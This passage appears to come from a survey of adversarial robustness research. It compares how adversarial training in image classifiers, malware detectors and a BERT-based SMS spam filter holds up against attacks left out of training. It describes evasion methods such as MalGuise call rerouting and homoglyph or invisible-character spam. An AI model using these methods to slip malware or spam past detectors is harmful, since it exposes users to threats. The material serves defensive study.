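An input whose strong measurement indicates class 1 while its weak ones indicate class −1 could come from class 1 after the max-norm attack or from class −1 after the L1 attack. The two cases are indistinguishable, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They call such pairs of attacks "mutually exclusive perturbations" and prove a nearly equal bound for the max norm combined with rotations and shifts.

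The CIFAR-10 results suggest that real images are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data.

On MNIST, they also found a more specific cause. The first layer of the network trained against max-norm attacks had learned to ignore any pixel value below about 0.3, the limit on each pixel's change during training. Most pixels in a digit image are blank, so a max-norm attacker can't raise them above this threshold. An L1 or Euclidean attacker can, by concentrating its changes on a few pixels.

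The threshold also produces gradient masking. Below it, a small change to a pixel doesn't affect the output, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find which pixels to raise. Gradient-based L1 and Euclidean attacks made the network look robust, but attacks that used only its outputs fooled it. A held-out test can falsely suggest robustness if the tester uses only gradient attacks.

### Visible masks

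Training on perturbed images can also protect against changes in some properties of an attack but not others. Zimmerli and colleagues covered photographs with semi-transparent grids of coloured polygons, which leave the subject recognisable. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with these grids over half of the training images. One version was trained on a single pattern of triangles in one colour scheme, at an opacity of 64 on a scale of 0 to 255. A second was trained on the same pattern in two colour schemes, and a third on random patterns in both schemes.

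The fine-tuned networks were robust to new mask shapes. Masks made of five-sided and 20-sided polygons fooled the original network on 38.7% and 46.8% of the images it had classified correctly, but fooled every fine-tuned version less than 16% of the time. New spacing and higher opacity also did little harm to the fine-tuned networks' accuracy.

New colours were harder. The network trained on one colour scheme made more errors on the other two, and all three versions did worse on a scheme that was new to all of them. More varied training reduced the problem. When the shape, layout and colours were all new, the version trained on random masks did best, by a margin of 18%. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 80% to 75–77%.

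Zimmerli and colleagues also compared models with six people, who each sorted 25 photographs per level of mask opacity into ten classes. The mask had the same colours as in training, but it used hexagons instead of triangles and a denser grid.

| Opacity | Original ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned on one triangle mask | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 64 | 89.3% | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| 96 | 52.1% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
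| 128 | 26.2% | 87.2% | 93.3% |

The fine-tuned network scored slightly higher than people at opacities 64 and 96, although the paper describes people as more robust at every opacity. People had a clear lead only at 128, and each of their scores is based on just 150 answers. The larger finding is that the fine-tuned network outperformed the original network on a mask that training did not include. However, these masks were not computed from any network's gradient, so the test provides little evidence of how the fine-tuned network would perform against an attacker who designed a mask for it.

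### Images unlike the training data

A model can also fail against a familiar attack when the image itself is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each test image lies from the training set. They took a network's internal features, written h, and averaged the distance to the five nearest training images:

D(x) = (1/5) · Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of small clothing pictures), attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often for images with a larger D. This held whether the features came from an ordinary or an adversarially trained network.

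This led them to the blind-spot attack, which has two steps. The attacker first changes the contrast and brightness of an image:

x′ = αx + β

Pixel values here run from −0.5 to 0.5, α is slightly below 1, and β is zero or slightly above. The resulting image x′ is still an ordinary image that people and the network classify correctly. The attacker then perturbs x′ within the usual max-norm budget.

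The table gives results for the adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues released, with blank pixel values converted to the usual scale of 0 to 1. Lowering the contrast makes a given perturbation relatively larger, so Zhang and colleagues also report results for a stricter budget of 0.3 × α. Success rates cover only images that the network classified correctly before the perturbation.

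| α, β | Blank pixels | Accuracy before perturbation | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget 0.3 × α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0 (unchanged) | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.9, 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9, 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.9% | 52.3% |
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.7, 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.5% |
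| 0.7, 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Changing the contrast of images can remove nearly all of an adversarially trained network's robustness without reducing its accuracy. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* attributes this to the changed images' distance from the training data, and argues that no practical dataset can cover all such gaps, or blind spots, in a high-dimensional space. It estimates that about half of CIFAR-10's test images lie in blind spots even before any change in contrast. Certified defences had similar weaknesses, because their designers could optimise the certificates only on training images.

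For MNIST, the threshold that Tramèr and Boneh found offers a simpler explanation. The highest value an attacker can give a background pixel is the value of the blank pixels plus the budget. For unchanged digits this maximum is 0.30, right at the threshold, and the attack succeeds 9.7% of the time. The success rate rises to 15.2% at 0.32, 75.2% at 0.35, about 94% at 0.40 and 99.6% at 0.50. Across the whole table, it never falls as the maximum rises. The network seems to have learned a trick that works only on blank backgrounds.

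The distance measure doesn't explain why the attack works, because Zhang and colleagues found that it hardly changed when they altered the contrast. They present this as a reason why a defender couldn't detect the attack. Their broader finding about distance doesn't depend on this case, but the striking MNIST figures may be due more to one shortcut than to high dimension.

### Malware detection

In security, attackers may alter an input in very different ways. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a detector that converts Windows programs into images and classifies them with a ResNet-18. Because malware changes over time, the detector combines a fixed set of older samples with 500 recent ones each month. The researchers tested it on the following month's malware, for five months in 2024.

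The tests used two attacks. The first was projected gradient descent on the image, with full knowledge of the detector and a max-norm limit of 2/255 or 8/255. The second, MalGuise, alters the program file by rerouting some function calls through added code that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. It uses the detector's scores to search for the best places to do this.

The study compared nine detectors: one undefended, six trained against gradient attacks and two trained against MalGuise. To make the comparison fair, it tested the attacks only on malware that all nine had detected.

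| Training | Success of gradient attacks | Success of MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 13% |
| Against gradient attacks | As low as 3.2% | No consistent improvement |
| Against MalGuise | 100% | 3% to 5% |

Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on but did not reliably protect against the other. At two of the three alarm thresholds, nearly all the detectors trained against gradient attacks did no better against MalGuise than the undefended detector, and some did worse. Li and colleagues point out that gradient attacks change every pixel slightly, while MalGuise changes a few areas of the image.

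One half of this result is weaker than the other. MalGuise fooled the undefended detector only 13% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and some of the monthly tests had fewer than 100 programs. The failure in the other direction is clear, at 100% for both budgets. But gradient attacks alter the image without ensuring that it still corresponds to a working program, so a malware author might not be able to use them directly.

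The perturbation size used in training also mattered for detectors. With the alarm threshold set to allow 2% false alarms, one kind of detector missed 70% of attacks at 8/255 when trained at 2/255, but only 9% when trained at 8/255.

Training against MalGuise on recent malware alone reduced the detection rate for unaltered malware by at most 4 percentage points. Including older malware lowered MalGuise's average success rate from 5.1% to 3.2%, but it reduced that detection rate by 32 to 44 points and took 77 times as long as training the undefended detector. None of the nine detectors was trained against both attacks, so the study does not show whether one model could withstand both.

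### Spam text messages

Results from spam filtering are more encouraging. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a filter based on the language model BERT and tested it on spam altered in nine ways. Six make visible changes to common spam words, such as adding a space or swapping two letters. The other three exploit how computers encode text by inserting invisible characters, replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet (homoglyphs), or using control characters that reverse the display order.

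For the held-out test, the researchers trained the filter on only two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters. They compared it with a filter trained on all nine. The table shows the share of altered spam each filter caught, with the first filter's two training attacks in bold.

| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
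| **Inserted letter** | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Similar-looking character, such as 0 for o | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| **Invisible characters** | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Reversed order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

On the five visible attacks left out of its training, the filter came within 2.3 percentage points of the filter with full training, and did slightly better on two of them. This is evidence that protection generalises within a family of attacks. The gains over the ordinary filter are only 2 to 3.3 points because that filter already caught at least 94% of these messages, but they eliminate about 40% to 86% of its errors.

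Homoglyphs were the clear failure, with a gap of 19.8 points. The filter would miss one in five spam messages that used them, though training on two other attacks had still nearly doubled the share it caught. The gap for reversed text was only 4.0 points. This attack also matters less in practice because its control characters, unlike homoglyphs and invisible characters, did not survive when the team sent real messages between phones.

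Salman and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against attacks of the same class as those used in training, but not reliably against others. It is hard to know in advance which attacks belong to the same class. For example, invisible characters and homoglyphs both exploit text encoding, but training on invisible characters did not close the gap on homoglyphs.

The size of the gaps is also slightly uncertain, because the paper describes the messages used for full adversarial training as coming from the test set in one place and from the training set in another. If some came from the test set, the fully trained filter's scores would be too high and the gaps too large. The paper states that the two-attack filter learned only from training messages.

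The filter trained on all nine attacks caught fewer messages with invisible characters than the one trained on two, and the share of legitimate messages it flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, about one in seven of the messages it flags is a false alarm, compared with about one in 18 for the ordinary filter.

Another option is to combine detectors. Salman and colleagues used three, including the filter trained on two attacks, and flagged a message if any of them did. This caught about 90% of homoglyph spam without training on homoglyphs, but it also raises the number of false alarms.

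### Training on several attacks at once

When a model fails against a held-out attack, the obvious response is to add that attack to training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this, both of which compute one perturbation of every type for each training image. The "max" strategy trains only on the perturbation with the highest loss, while "avg" trains on all of them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can use whichever type works on each image.

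| Training | Max norm or L1 | Max norm or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Max norm only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row shows the limit if a single network matched each specialised one and the different attacks succeeded on the same images. Training on both types comes within about 5 points of that limit, so the conflict is far milder on photographs than in the artificial task.

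*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a 2019 paper that proposes a rival method, suggests that restarting the attacks from random points might lower these scores. Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts for their main gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, so any further drop is probably small.

The results were worse on MNIST. Separate networks could resist attacks bounded in the max norm, the Euclidean norm or the L1 norm, but a network trained on all three attacks reached only about 50% accuracy against them. It had again learned to threshold pixel values, which stopped the max-norm attack and also removed the useful gradient that the other two attacks needed. The network therefore learned to resist only weak versions of the L1 and Euclidean attacks. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that don't use the gradient, which would take a lot of computation.

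The computation needed to generate perturbations grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types. The networks trained on two types also classified every perturbed CIFAR-10 training image correctly, but their test accuracy was far lower, so they may have memorised images because they lacked features that withstand both attacks. More data may help. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained models on L1, Euclidean and max-norm attacks together, using at most 10,000 images, and found that test errors fell as the number of images grew.

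Better training methods are still raising the scores. *S2O* (2026) extends an existing method for training against several norms by adding a term based on the statistics of the network's weights. It reports record CIFAR-10 accuracy against an attacker who can choose among the same three norms. Such a score cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging norm alone.

Adding attacks to training can also weaken resistance to other attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) examines 21 attacks, starting from a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted max-norm perturbations. Further training on small, norm-limited perturbations improved resistance to most of the visible changes, such as image corruptions, but training on most of those visible changes weakened resistance to the small perturbations. Part of that loss may be forgetting, because the network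 started out specialised in resisting max-norm perturbations.

Even a model that withstands each type separately may fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh split the budget, using a share β for one type and 1 − β for the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norms brings no advantage. If the full budget of one lowers the score by A and that of the other by B, the mixture lowers it by at most:

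βA + (1 − β)B

This is never more than the larger of A and B. The CIFAR-10 network behaved almost as predicted, and its accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker combined max-norm and L1 perturbations.

Rotations and shifts move pixels instead of adding to them, so a limit on the size of the added perturbation doesn't apply. Combining a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller max-norm perturbation reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although both networks had been trained on each type of attack.
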